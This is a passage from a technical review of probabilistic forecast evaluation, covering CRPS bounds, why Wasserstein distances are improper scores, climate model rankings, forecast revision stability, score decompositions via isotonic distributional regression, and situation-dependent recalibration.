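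If only some of the parcels take the new routes, and the firm cannot tell which, the expected gain from recalibration is a weighted average of the gains in the two cases. It is positive as long as fewer than about 32% of parcels take the new routes.

### A small change cannot bring a large gain

The distance between two forecasts does limit how much their scores can differ. For any outcome y, the difference in CRPS is

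CRPS(F, y) − CRPS(G, y) = ∫ [(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² − (G(x) − 1{y ≤ x})²] dx.

Because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), this equals

∫ (F(x) − G(x)) (F(x) + G(x) − 2 × 1{y ≤ x}) dx.

F + G lies between 0 and 2, and twice the step is either 0 or 2, so the second factor is never below −2 or above 2. Therefore

|CRPS(F, y) − CRPS(G, y)| ≤ 2 ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx = 2 W₁(F, G).

Dombry and Zaoui use this bound to show that a model's average CRPS cannot jump when its parameters change slightly. The bound holds for every outcome, so it also holds for averages over any set of cases.

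The two delivery forecasts are 0.314 days apart, so their scores can differ by at most 0.63 days on any parcel. The largest actual difference among the arrival times tabulated earlier was 0.17 days, for a parcel one day late.

The factor of 2 is still necessary. Suppose one forecast puts all its probability on day 10, and another puts 99% on day 10 and 1% on day 20. The W₁ distance between them is 0.1 days. If the parcel arrives on day 20, the first forecast scores 10 and the second 9.80, a difference of almost 0.2 days. Corrections to a thin tail come close to the limit when the outcome lands in that tail. A correction that shifts the whole forecast changes the CRPS by at most the size of the shift, because the spread term stays the same.

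Analysts can use the bound to check their calculations. If recalibration moved a set of forecasts by an average W₁ of 0.02 days, but the calculated average CRPS gain is 0.1 days, the calculation contains an error. The two averages may cover different parcels or use different units.

A large W₁ distance between two forecasts does not guarantee a large difference in CRPS. For example, normal distributions with variance 1 centred at −1 and 1 are 2 units apart, but they get the same CRPS if the outcome is 0. A small W₁ distance also does not limit the difference in logarithmic score. If a correction removes the last millionth of probability from a region, it can add very little to W₁ but make the logarithmic score infinitely bad when the outcome falls there.

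### Why the Wasserstein distance is a poor score

W₁ is measured in days and is easy to picture, so an analyst might also want to use it to judge forecast quality, by measuring how far each forecast was from the outcome. This distance is E|X − y|, which is the CRPS without its spread term.

Averaged over the outcomes, the distance between the forecast and the outcome is E|X − Y|, where X is a draw from the forecast and Y is the outcome. Let h(x) = E|x − Y| be the expected absolute error of the single value x. The forecast's expected distance is the average of h(x) over its draws. This average cannot be lower than the smallest value of h, which occurs at the median of the outcomes. The forecast with the smallest expected distance therefore puts all its probability on the median, however uncertain the outcome is.

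A forecaster does not have to go that far to profit. Let the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution:

| Forecast | Expected W₁ to the outcome | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, standard deviation 1 | 1.128 | 0.564 |
| Correct centre, standard deviation ½ | 0.892 | 0.610 |
| The median alone | 0.798 | 0.798 |

A faulty recalibration map that halved the width of a correct forecast would make it look 21% better by W₁, when it would actually be 8% worse by the CRPS. Rejecting a good recalibration is probably the more likely mistake in practice, because so many forecasts are overconfident. If the baseline has a standard deviation of ½ and recalibration correctly doubles it, W₁ to the outcomes rises from 0.892 to 1.128, and an analyst who relied on W₁ would discard the correction.

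Using a larger p does not help. The squared W₂ distance to a single outcome is the squared error of the forecast's mean plus the forecast's variance, so a forecaster can lower it by claiming more certainty.

### One forecast against many outcomes

Sometimes one forecast distribution applies to many outcomes. The courier might issue a single distribution for all the parcels on a route and compare it with the distribution of their arrival times. With thousands of parcels, the observed distribution is close to the true one, so W₁ seems a reasonable way to rank forecasts. The problem with single outcomes partly remains when there are only a few parcels.

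Thorarinsdottir and colleagues give a condition that a divergence should meet before anyone uses it for such rankings. Let k independent outcomes come from the true distribution H, and let Ĥₖ be their stepped CDF, which gives each outcome a probability of 1/k. A divergence d is *k-proper* if

E d(H, Ĥₖ) ≤ E d(F, Ĥₖ)

for every forecast F and every true distribution H. In other words, a forecaster who knows the truth cannot expect to do better by reporting something else. With k = 1 this is the usual condition for a proper score.

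W₁ does not meet this requirement. In their example, the outcomes are uniform between 0 and 1. For k = 1, a forecast that puts all its probability on ½ is on average ¼ away from the outcome, because the outcome's distance from ½ is uniform between 0 and ½. The true distribution is on average ⅓ away, the mean distance between two uniform draws, so it scores worse than the point forecast.

For k = 2, the point forecast no longer beats the true distribution, because its expected distance is 0.250 and the true distribution's is 0.229. But a forecast that puts half the probability on ⅓ and half on ⅔, the average positions of the smaller and larger of two uniform draws, has an expected distance of 0.198. For general k, the corresponding forecast puts probability 1/k on each of the points 1/(k+1), 2/(k+1), …, k/(k+1). Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found in simulations that this forecast beats the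 true distribution for every k up to 25. They conclude that W₁ favors climate models whose simulations vary too little.

A false forecast can beat the true distribution because a small sample is lumpy, so a forecast with lumps in the expected places resembles it more closely than the smooth true distribution does. As the number of outcomes k grows, the sample approaches the true distribution, and the expected distance between the two shrinks to zero. For uniform outcomes, that distance is roughly 0.31/√k, or 0.03 with 100 outcomes. By the triangle inequality, a false forecast can then beat the true distribution only if it lies within twice that distance of it, about 0.06. The problem never quite disappears, but as k grows, any false forecast that can still win is so close to the true distribution that its error is harmless.

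Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call a divergence *asymptotically proper* if the condition holds in the limit of large k. W₁ meets this weaker requirement for distributions with a finite mean. They still advise against relying on asymptotic propriety, because the number of years or places in a study is often fixed and it is hard to know whether that number is large enough.

The Cramér distance avoids the difficulty for every k. At each threshold x, the sample CDF has mean H(x) and variance H(x)(1 − H(x))/k, so

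E Cramér distance(F, Ĥₖ) = Cramér distance(F, H) + (1/k) ∫ H(x)(1 − H(x)) dx.

The sampling noise adds the same amount to every forecast's expected distance, so it does not affect the ranking. With one uniform outcome, the true distribution has an expected distance of 1/6 and the point forecast at ½ has 1/4. W₁ reverses this order because its absolute value prevents the noise from separating into a term that is the same for every forecast.

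Thorarinsdottir and colleagues prove that the divergence belonging to any proper score is k-proper for every sample size k. The Cramér distance is the divergence belonging to the CRPS, so ranking forecasts by their Cramér distance to a sample of k outcomes gives the same order as ranking them by their average CRPS over those outcomes.

Several other familiar distances can also favor a wrong forecast over the true one. With one uniform outcome, a forecast that puts half its probability on 0 and half on 1 has a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of ½, while the true distribution averages ¾. Similar forecasts beat the truth in simulations up to k = 5. The *Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of probabilities, has the same flaw. If it rains on 25% of days, a forecaster who states a 10% chance of rain has an expected Hellinger distance of 0.38 from a single day's outcome, while one who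 states the correct 25% has 0.45. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the Hellinger distance belongs to a large family, the φ-divergences, in which only the Kullback–Leibler divergence corresponds to a proper score.

Even a measure that compares only means can mislead. Dividing the squared difference between the means by the forecast's own variance gives a unitless number, which is convenient for averaging, but a forecaster can make that number as small as they like by inflating the variance.

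These objections don't apply to using W₁ to measure the distance between a baseline and its recalibrated version, because both are known distributions and there is no sample for a forecaster to exploit. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also limit their warning to rankings, and say it may not apply to hypothesis testing.

### Ranking climate models by their temperature extremes

Climate models are a natural case for comparing one distribution with many outcomes. Only the distribution over the whole period of a simulation of 1961 to 1990 can be compared with observations, because the simulation is not meant to reproduce the weather of a particular year such as 1975.

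Thorarinsdottir and colleagues ranked 15 models in this way on their simulations of yearly maximum temperature over Europe. They divided the region into 154 grid boxes, calculated the Cramér distance between the simulated and observed distributions in each box, and averaged the distances. Each distribution had 30 values, not far above the sample sizes at which W₁ was misleading in the simulations with uniform outcomes.

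The observations came from two *reanalyses*, reconstructions of past weather on a regular grid, one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and one from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. The reanalyses disagree with each other, especially along the Mediterranean and Baltic coasts. The size of this disagreement is a realistic target for the models, since no model can be expected to match the observations better than the two reanalyses match each other. Three of the 15 models reached it. Measuring only the squared difference between means, instead of comparing the whole distributions, gave a similar ranking of the models here.

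*Evaluation of CMIP5 and CMIP6 simulations of historical surface air temperature extremes* (2020) extended the comparison to Europe and North America, to monthly maximum and minimum temperatures, and to two newer generations of models, CMIP5 and CMIP6. It reports that several models again did about as well as a second set of observational data. Whether CMIP6 was better than CMIP5 depended on the reference. The two performed about equally well against HadEX2, a data set built from station records. More of the CMIP6 models were near the top when the reference was ERA5, a reanalysis. *Evaluating temperature extremes in CMIP6 simulations using statistically proper evaluation methods* (Thorarinsdottir, Sillmann and colleagues, 2021) adds that the models as a whole came closer to ERA5 than to HadEX2. So a proper distance does not settle which forecast is better if the record of outcomes is in doubt.

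Resin and colleagues compared 29 climate models using the European summer maxima from this work, in 136 grid cells. An average Cramér distance shows that a model is wrong but not in which direction. They therefore split the distance into shift and dispersion, and found that most models had one dominant shift, too warm or too cold across most of Europe, which a simple correction might remove. One model, HadGEM2-ES, had upward and downward shifts of similar size because it was too warm in some cells and too cold in others, so a single correction for the whole continent would have improved it little.

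W₁ gives greater weight to spread, which lowered HadCM3's rank and made two models near the top, HadGEM2-CC and CCSM4, swap places. In small samples, W₁ is also biased towards narrow distributions, which would count against a model that is too wide, though it is unclear how much this bias contributed. Resin and colleagues prefer the Cramér distance for ranking because it is proper.

### Forecasts that change before the outcome is known

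Weather centres and planners often issue several forecasts for the same day, each replacing the last. These revisions offer a direct test of whether the size of a change is related to forecast quality.

Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024), in *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*, studied ensemble forecasts from three weather centres in the 2019 to 2021 hurricane seasons. They used 139 occasions when all three centres had issued six forecasts in a row, 12 hours apart, for the same storm and the same hour. For each forecast, they measured how far the storm's forecast position was to the left or right of its actual track. They measured the error with the CRPS and the change from one forecast to the next with the Cramér distance, a method that Richardson, Cloke and Pappenberger (2020) had introduced for large-scale weather patterns.

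The average change can be high because the forecasts are moving steadily towards the right answer or because they are swinging back and forth. For Hurricane Laura in August 2020, successive European forecasts alternated for two days between landfall on the western and central Gulf coast. To separate the two cases, Richardson and colleagues subtract a share of the distance between the first and last forecasts from the average change. A series that swings and ends near where it began keeps most of its score, while a steady drift loses at least most of it.

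They found no link between jumpiness and skill, and advise forecasters not to treat agreement between successive forecasts as a sign of confidence. This result concerns individual storms. Upgrades at two of the centres reduced overall jumpiness and improved the forecasts of storm tracks, so better systems may well be less jumpy, even if a steady run of forecasts for a given storm is no more likely to be right.

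The size of a revision can still matter for its own sake. In *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026) measure forecast quality with the CRPS and the size of revisions with W₁. They begin with two artificial forecasters that differ only in the size of their revisions. Each issues three forecasts of the demand for a product. Half of each forecast is the true distribution, and the other half is a normal curve whose centre is off by 8 units in the first forecast, 4 in the second and 2 in the third. The stable forecaster's error stays on the same side, while the unstable one's changes sides each time.

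| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS of the three forecasts | 2.91, 1.43, 0.83 | 2.91, 1.44, 0.83 |
| W₁, first to second forecast | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| W₁, second to third forecast | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| W₁, first to third forecast | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The unstable forecaster's revisions are three times as large as the stable forecaster's, but their forecasts are equally good. In the stable case, half the probability moves from +8 to +4, so W₁, the average distance moved, is 2 units. In the unstable case, half the probability moves from +8 to −4, so W₁ is 6 units.

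Van Belle and colleagues then let a shop use these forecasts to order stock. The shop could order early at a low price and change the order later for a fee. With the stable forecasts, its profit was 0.8% to 1.2% higher when the product sold at 10 per unit, and 2.1% to 3.5% higher when it sold at 5, depending on how the shop chose its early orders. If the shop waited for the last forecast before ordering anything, the profits were identical, because revisions cost money only when the shop had already acted on an earlier forecast.

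Their forecasting method puts both measures into one training objective,

(1 − λ) × CRPS + λ × W₁ between successive forecasts,

with each term scaled to the usual variation of the series. They tested it on 48,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition and on daily sales of 3,049 Walmart products from the M5 competition. Small values of λ brought large reductions in revisions:

| Increase in CRPS | Reduction in revisions, M4 | Reduction in revisions, M5 |
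|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% | 60% |
| 1% | 30% | 65% |
| 5% | 57% | 86% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |

Making forecasts more stable raised CRPS less on the Walmart data (M5) than on M4 because new observations added less information there. Never revising the first forecast for a given date would raise CRPS by 29% on M4 but only 4% on M5. Van Belle and colleagues also tried a version of W₁ that gives more weight to the tails, for users such as stock planners who depend on a high quantile. For the same 1% increase in CRPS on M4, it reduced revisions in the tails by 51%, compared with 40% for the ordinary version, but it made the tails less accurate.

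When a courier re-estimates its recalibration map every month, each new map changes forecasts that customers may already have used to make plans. W₁ measures how much the forecasts change, but only a proper score, such as the CRPS, can show whether they improved.

### Measure each case before averaging

Both kinds of comparison give wrong results if the analyst pools the forecasts first. Suppose two forecasters predict the same quantity on two days. One issues N(−1, 1) on Monday and N(1, 1) on Tuesday, and the other issues them in the opposite order. Their pooled forecasts have the same distribution, so the distance between them is 0. But the W₁ distance between their forecasts is 2 on each day, so averaging the daily distances gives 2.

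The mistake can hide a large difference in quality. If the first forecaster was right on both days, their expected CRPS is 0.56 and the other forecaster's is 1.54.

Under both W₁ and the Cramér distance, the pooled forecasts are at most as far apart as the daily forecasts are on average, because the gap between the two pooled CDFs at any threshold is the average of the daily gaps, and gaps of opposite sign cancel.

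Pooling can mislead even when the changes to individual forecasts only partly cancel. Suppose the courier's forecast means are normally distributed across deliveries with a standard deviation of 3 days. Pooled over all deliveries, the baseline forecast is then normal with variance 10. The pooled recalibrated forecast has the same mean and variance, and its skewness is only 0.06 because the spread between deliveries mostly hides the shape of each forecast. W₁ between the two pooled forecasts is about 0.03 days, a tenth of the 0.314 days by which recalibration moved each individual forecast.

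Comparing pooled forecasts with pooled outcomes has the same weakness. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the forecaster who knew every mean and the one who always issued the long-run distribution both matched the pooled outcomes perfectly. The climate studies avoid part of this problem by calculating a distance in each grid cell before averaging. Pooling the cells could have canceled out the warm and cold errors of HadGEM2-ES.

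In *Verification*, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) distinguish scoring rules, which apply to a single forecast and its outcome, from divergences, which apply to one predictive distribution and the distribution of a series of outcomes. When the forecast changes from case to case, as the courier's does, the comparison should therefore start with a score for each parcel.

They also warn that average scores are comparable only over the same set of cases, since some days are harder to predict than others. If the courier scores its baseline on summer parcels and its recalibrated forecast on December parcels, the difference may come entirely from the Christmas rush. A common remedy is to divide by the score of a reference forecast and express the result as a percentage improvement. But Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen point out that the resulting *skill score* can be improper even when the underlying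 score is proper, so the reference has to be chosen carefully. Scoring both forecasts on every parcel and averaging the differences avoids the problem.

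## Which part of a forecast's error can recalibration remove?

Recalibration aims for uniform PIT values, but these do not prove that it worked. The simulation by Gneiting and colleagues that showed this earlier for two forecasters includes two more. In each of 10,000 cases, the computer draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then draws the outcome from N(μ, 1), a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Four forecasters predict the outcome:

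- The *ideal* forecaster knows μ and issues N(μ, 1).
- The *climatological* forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, N(0, 2).
- The *unfocused* forecaster knows μ but tosses a coin, and issues an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and either N(μ + 1, 1) or N(μ − 1, 1).
- *Hamill's* forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised the example, picks at random from N(μ + ½, 1), N(μ − ½, 1) and N(μ, 1.69).

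All four PIT histograms look flat. The central intervals also contain about the right share of outcomes, but their widths and the average scores differ:

| | Ideal | Climatological | Unfocused | Hamill's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the 50% interval | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.1% | 50.9% |
| Outcomes inside the 90% interval | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| Average width of the 90% interval | 3.29 | 4.65 | 3.68 | 3.62 |
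| Average CRPS (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Average logarithmic score (higher is better) | −1.41 | −1.75 | −1.53 | −1.52 |

The unfocused forecaster's errors cancel exactly. Let μ + x be the forecast's p-quantile when the coin adds a component above μ. The outcome falls below this quantile with probability Φ(x). When the coin adds a component below μ, the p-quantile is one unit lower, and the probability is Φ(x − 1). The average is ½Φ(x) + ½Φ(x − 1), which is the forecast CDF at its p-quantile, so it equals p. The errors of Hamill's forecaster nearly cancel, and the CDF of its PIT values never differs from the uniform CDF by more than 0.0032.

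A recalibration map estimated from any of these records would be almost exactly R(p) = p, so it would leave the climatological forecaster's CRPS 39% above the ideal forecaster's.

### Splitting the average CRPS into three parts

To find out how much of a score recalibration could remove, forecasters split the average CRPS:

average CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Arnold and colleagues trace this split to work on yes-or-no forecasts by Murphy in 1973, and describe a general recipe for it. It needs three average scores on the same outcomes:

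1. the score of the forecasts as issued;
2. the score of an ideally recalibrated version of them;
3. the score of a constant forecast, which gives every case the distribution of all the outcomes in the record.

*Miscalibration* is the first score minus the second, which is how much the forecaster loses by stating the wrong probabilities. *Discrimination* is the third score minus the second. It measures how much better the recalibrated forecasts do than the constant one because they tell cases apart, so higher is better. *Uncertainty* is the third score, which depends only on the outcomes.

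In the delivery example, suppose again that the forecast means vary between parcels with a standard deviation of 3 days. The baseline's expected CRPS is 0.526 days, the recalibrated forecast's is 0.500, and a constant forecast would score 1.782. The split is therefore

0.526 = 0.026 − 1.282 + 1.782.

Recalibration can remove the 0.026. To get below 0.500, the courier would have to learn more about each parcel.

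In the simulation, the ideal and climatological forecasters both have zero miscalibration and an expected uncertainty of 0.80. They differ only in discrimination, which is 0.23 for the ideal forecaster and zero for the climatological one. That difference comes entirely from the information in their forecasts, which recalibration cannot supply.

In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove a similar result for forecasts of categories under any proper score. In their example, an event has a 90% chance in half the cases and a 10% chance in the other half, but the forecaster always states 50%. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Of this, 0.16 comes from failing to distinguish the two kinds of case, and 0.09 comes from uncertainty that would remain even if the forecaster could. Any correction based on the stated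 probability alone can reduce only the miscalibration, which is already zero.

### How to find the ideally recalibrated version

The second step in the recipe is the difficult one. In 2005, Candille and Talagrand proposed grouping all cases with the same forecast and replacing that forecast with the distribution of their outcomes. This is right in theory, but real forecasts are almost never identical, so each case forms its own group. The "recalibrated" forecast then puts all its probability on the value that occurred, and its CRPS is zero. The method therefore attributes the entire score to miscalibration, however good the forecasts are.

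Hersbach's method from 2000 checks how often the outcome falls below each gap between neighbouring ensemble members, compares this with the nominal frequency, and weights the squared differences by the average width of the gap. Subtracting this miscalibration term from the CRPS leaves what meteorologists call the potential CRPS. The method is fast, but its discrimination term is a remainder and can be negative. Even a constant forecast, which cannot tell any cases apart, can get a nonzero discrimination term. Arnold and colleagues also show that uniform PIT values are neither necessary nor sufficient for Hersbach's miscalibration term to be zero.

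They propose *isotonic distributional regression* (IDR) instead, a method from Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2020), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*. It assumes only that a forecast of later arrival should go with later arrivals. One forecast counts as later than another if its CDF is nowhere higher, which statisticians call the *stochastic order*. The steps are:

1. Sort the cases from the earliest forecast to the latest.
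2. Choose a threshold day, and mark each parcel 1 if it arrived by then and 0 if it did not.
3. Wherever the marks rise from one parcel to the next, replace the neighbours involved with their average. Repeat until the values never rise.
4. Do the same for every other threshold. The fitted values for one parcel, taken across all thresholds, are its new CDF.

Four parcels are enough to show this. All four forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 day, so sorting them by mean puts them in stochastic order. The threshold is day 9.5.

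| Forecast mean | Arrival | Mark | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 10.2 | 0 | ½ |
| 10 | 9.4 | 1 | ½ |
| 11 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle two parcels arrived in the wrong order, so IDR pools them and gives each a 50% chance of arriving at 9.4 and a 50% chance of arriving at 10.2. It gives the first and last parcels a 100% chance of arriving at their actual times. The average CRPS is 0.51 for the original forecasts, 0.10 for the IDR forecasts and 0.71 for the constant forecast. Miscalibration is therefore 0.41, discrimination 0.61 and uncertainty 0.71.

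With so few parcels, the miscalibration term greatly overstates the miscalibration of the original forecasts, because IDR was fitted to these outcomes and reproduces two of them exactly. More data reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), which applies an isotonic split to yes-or-no probabilities, warns that the fit can be optimistic in finite samples and treats it as a description, not a deployable correction.

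Henzi and colleagues prove that this solution has a lower average CRPS on the same data than any other set of forecasts that respects the order. It is also the best under a broad class of other proper scores. However, it has steps instead of a density, so it cannot be used to split the logarithmic score.

Arnold and colleagues favor IDR because the three terms are never negative, a constant forecast always gets zero discrimination, and the analyst doesn't have to choose bins or smoothing. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) extends the split to interval forecasts.

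When too few pairs of forecasts are comparable, IDR fits the outcomes almost perfectly and fails in the same way as Candille and Talagrand's method. Two normal forecasts with different standard deviations, for example, always cross, so neither is later than the other. The crossings are often far out in a tail, so Arnold and colleagues compare such forecasts only over a bounded range that includes all the outcomes. IDR's computing time also grows with the square of the number of cases, so they still recommend a modified version of Hersbach's method for very large collections of ensembles.

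### Rainfall forecasts in four cities

Arnold and colleagues applied the split to forecasts of 24-hour rainfall at Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich, one to five days ahead. The baseline was the 52-member ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Several post-processing methods were fitted to data from 2007 to 2014, and the evaluation covered 2015 and 2016.

For the original one-day forecasts at Frankfurt, the average CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty 1.21 mm. The other two terms depend heavily on the method:

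| Method of splitting | Miscalibration (mm) | Discrimination (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Candille and Talagrand | 0.75 | 1.21 |
| IDR | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Each quantile separately | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Each threshold separately | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Hersbach, modified | 0.08 | 0.54 |

Excluding the first row, miscalibration accounts for 11% to 45% of the score. Most of this ordering is mathematically necessary, because the IDR term tests a stricter kind of calibration and so can never be smaller than the terms that treat thresholds or quantiles separately. Some of the 0.34 may also come from IDR fitting chance patterns in two years of weather. A claim that recalibration could remove a given share of the error therefore means little unless it names the method.

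At all four places, the original ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. Post-processing lowered the CRPS considerably. Among the corrected forecasts, EMOS and a censored logistic regression, which both impose a fixed shape, discriminated best. Bayesian model averaging, which mixes a separate curve for each member, and IDR used as a forecasting method discriminated less well but were better calibrated. The CRPS rose at longer lead times because discrimination fell, and recalibration cannot reverse that.

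### Why a single map leaves discrimination unchanged

EMOS and Bayesian model averaging can change discrimination because they rebuild each forecast from the ensemble's members, but a single strictly increasing recalibration map R cannot change discrimination when it is measured with IDR.

Suppose forecast i is earlier than forecast j, so that Fᵢ(x) ≥ Fⱼ(x) for every x. Since R is increasing, R(Fᵢ(x)) ≥ R(Fⱼ(x)) for every x, so the recalibrated forecasts are in the same order. Because R is strictly increasing, the converse also holds, and two forecasts that crossed before recalibration still cross afterwards. IDR uses only the order of the forecasts and the outcomes, so it returns the same ideal versions before and after recalibration, with the same average score. The constant forecast is also unchanged. Discrimination and uncertainty therefore stay fixed, and the whole change in the average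 CRPS on those data is a change in miscalibration.

Miscalibration cannot fall below zero, so no strictly increasing map could have improved the Frankfurt forecasts by more than 0.34 mm on the same data. The limit for a single map is usually lower, because IDR can correct early and late forecasts differently.

If R has flat stretches, it still preserves every order relation but may create new ones by making parts of two curves equal. These further restrict the IDR fit, so discrimination can fall but not rise. An empirical CDF is flat between any two neighbouring PIT values, which is a reason to smooth it. In classification, *Calibration in Context* (2026) found that a simple smoothing of isotonic fits preserved discrimination and gave the best overall performance. The courier's exact map is also flat, up to p = 0.159, but this does not reduce discrimination because all its baseline forecasts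 have the same shape and their order depends only on their means.

Wu and Griffin derive an upper limit on the expected improvement in the logarithmic score without using IDR. The expected gain from a recalibration map is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the PIT distribution from the uniform distribution, minus the PIT distribution's divergence from the distribution that the map implies. The gain is largest when the map matches the PIT distribution exactly. If the PIT values are already uniform, no map can improve the expected score.

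### Errors that cancel across situations

Suppose half of the courier's parcels go to cities and half to villages, and every forecast is normal with a standard deviation of 1 day. City parcels arrive on average half a day before the forecast mean and village parcels half a day after it. Within each group the errors are normal with variance 0.75. Pooled over both groups, the errors are almost normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, so R(p) never differs from p by more than 0.004.

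The best single map leaves the expected CRPS at 0.566 days. Correcting the two groups separately would lower it by 14%, to 0.489 days. This requires the address, which the baseline forecast did not use. Recalibration that uses the address can therefore improve discrimination as well as calibration.

Sometimes an error can be identified from the forecast itself. Whenever Hamill's forecaster states a variance of 1.69, the forecast has the right centre but is too wide. Narrowing these forecasts to the true distribution would lower their expected CRPS by 0.011. A single map estimated from all the PIT values does not narrow them, because pooling them with the other forecasts hides the excess width.

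Shahroudi and Kull, who study errors among the highest outcomes, describe uniform PIT values as a pooled target, an average over all the forecasts. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) notes that no procedure can guarantee exact coverage in every situation without further assumptions. Corrections that depend on the situation therefore need an assumption, usually that similar cases have similar errors.

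### Recalibration that depends on the situation

Torres, Nott and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Local Recalibration of Neural Networks*, learn each correction from the most similar past cases. Their method has three steps:

1. Compute the PIT values for a set of past cases that the network did not train on.
2. For a new case, find the k past cases with the most similar inputs. The comparison can also use one of the network's inner layers, which summarize the inputs in fewer numbers.
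3. Put the PIT values of those k cases into the new forecast's quantile function. The resulting values, weighted by similarity, form the recalibrated forecast.

With k equal to the whole record and equal weights, this is ordinary recalibration with the empirical CDF.

The test used 100,000 simulated cases in which the outcome rises along a curve and becomes more variable as it does. The baseline forecast was deliberately wrong. It assumed a straight line with a constant spread, so it was too high in some regions and too low in others. The local version of the recalibration used the 1,000 nearest cases.

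| | Baseline | One map | Local recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Typical (root mean square) error of the forecast mean | 121 | 122 | 17 |
| Outcomes inside the 95% interval | 93.78% | 94.65% | 94.96% |

The single map brought coverage close to 95% but left most of the error. Checking only coverage would have revealed little wrong even with the baseline.

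The gains on real data were smaller. For the prices of 53,940 diamonds, a neural network's 90% intervals contained 93.3% of prices in the test set. One isotonic map reduced this to 89.8% and local recalibration to 89.6%, so both fixed the overall coverage. The typical error of the predicted price stayed at $558 with the single map and fell to $543 with the local method. A simpler regression model had more local error to remove, and its typical error fell from $799 to $789 with one map and to $751 with the local method. Local recalibration slows prediction because every new forecast requires a search for similar cases. A small k captures local errors better but leaves fewer PIT values to estimate the correction from.

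When past cases are scarce, it can help to restrict the shape of the correction. Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, estimate the distribution of the PIT value given the situation. They assume that in every situation its CDF has the form

G(p) = 1 − (1 − pᵃ)ᵇ,

a close relative of the beta curve, and let a statistical model predict a and b from the current conditions. The recalibrated CDF is G(F(x)), as before, but with a different G for each situation. A plot of G also shows a human forecaster what is wrong with the baseline under these conditions, for example that it is too low and too wide.

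They applied this to 24-hour forecasts of the strength of Atlantic tropical storms. The baseline was a normal curve of fixed width for the errors of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. A neural network predicted a and b from 14 quantities, such as humidity, wind shear and the storm's current strength, each measured at three times over the previous 12 hours. The network was trained on 171 storms between 2000 and 2015 and tested on 1,274 forecasts for 95 storms between 2016 and 2022. The tail score in the table is a version of the CRPS that counts only the region above the 95th percentile of the errors.

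| | CRPS before (knots) | CRPS after | Tail score before | Tail score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All storms | 6.72 | 6.65 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Categories 3 to 5 | 7.72 | 7.58 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Rapid intensification | 11.20 | 11.08 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

The CRPS improved by 1% overall, and the tail score by 18%. The overall CRPS gain of 0.07 knots is weak evidence by itself, because there were only 95 storms and successive forecasts for the same storm are not independent.

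A fully flexible version, which did not fix the form of G, made the forecasts worse. It raised the root mean square error of the forecast mean from 12.11 to 12.96 knots, while the restricted version lowered it to 12.05. Cucuzzella and colleagues expect the flexible version to become attractive with larger sets of past cases, and recommend it for baselines that have no fixed form, such as those produced by a generative AI model. They warn that a correction can make a forecast worse if the conditions it uses leave out something important.

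Situations can also change over time. Wu and Griffin adjust the recalibration map after every outcome, in the direction that would have most improved the latest logarithmic score. This map changes only after errors appear, so they add a second map, which a neural network sets from the shape of the current forecast before the outcome is known. In simulations where the errors switched between regimes, combining the two maps gave the best logarithmic score. On forecasts of nine exchange rates and US inflation, time-varying recalibration made the PIT values more uniform. Accuracy improved most clearly where the original forecasts were poorly calibrated, as the ceiling on the gain implies.

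### Distances between PIT values and the uniform distribution

Studies of recalibration often report the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the PIT values and the uniform distribution. This distance measures miscalibration, not the difference between two forecasts. Torres and colleagues mention this use, along with the *Cramér–von Mises distance*, which is based on squared gaps between the CDFs of the same two distributions. Cucuzzella and colleagues calculate a similar squared distance separately for each situation and use it to flag the conditions in which the baseline is unreliable.

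With p = 1, the Wasserstein distance on the PIT scale is

∫₀¹ |R(p) − p| dp,

which lacks the division by the baseline density that gives W₁ between two forecasts the outcome's unit. In the delivery example, the distance on the PIT scale is 0.077. It would stay the same if the forecasts and errors were ten times as wide, whereas W₁ between the forecasts would grow tenfold. Cucuzzella and colleagues divide squared gaps by the density in the same way, which turns an error in the estimated map into a Cramér distance between the recalibrated forecast and the truth.

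The PIT distance is a poor way to judge a correction on the data used to fit it. A map that follows the empirical CDF of the PIT values in those data makes them almost perfectly uniform, whether or not it will help with new cases. The PIT distance also doesn't reflect errors that cancel each other out. For the city and village parcels, it is below 0.004, although the right correction would move every forecast by about half a day.

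## What did the choice of measure change in published studies?

Researchers who recalibrate forecasts seldom report the same measures, so the size of the benefit they report depends partly on which measures they chose. Four groups of studies give enough detail to show how much the choice matters. They cover weather forecasts corrected by EMOS, influenza forecasts, neural networks, and a comparison of AI with physics-based weather models.

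### UK temperatures

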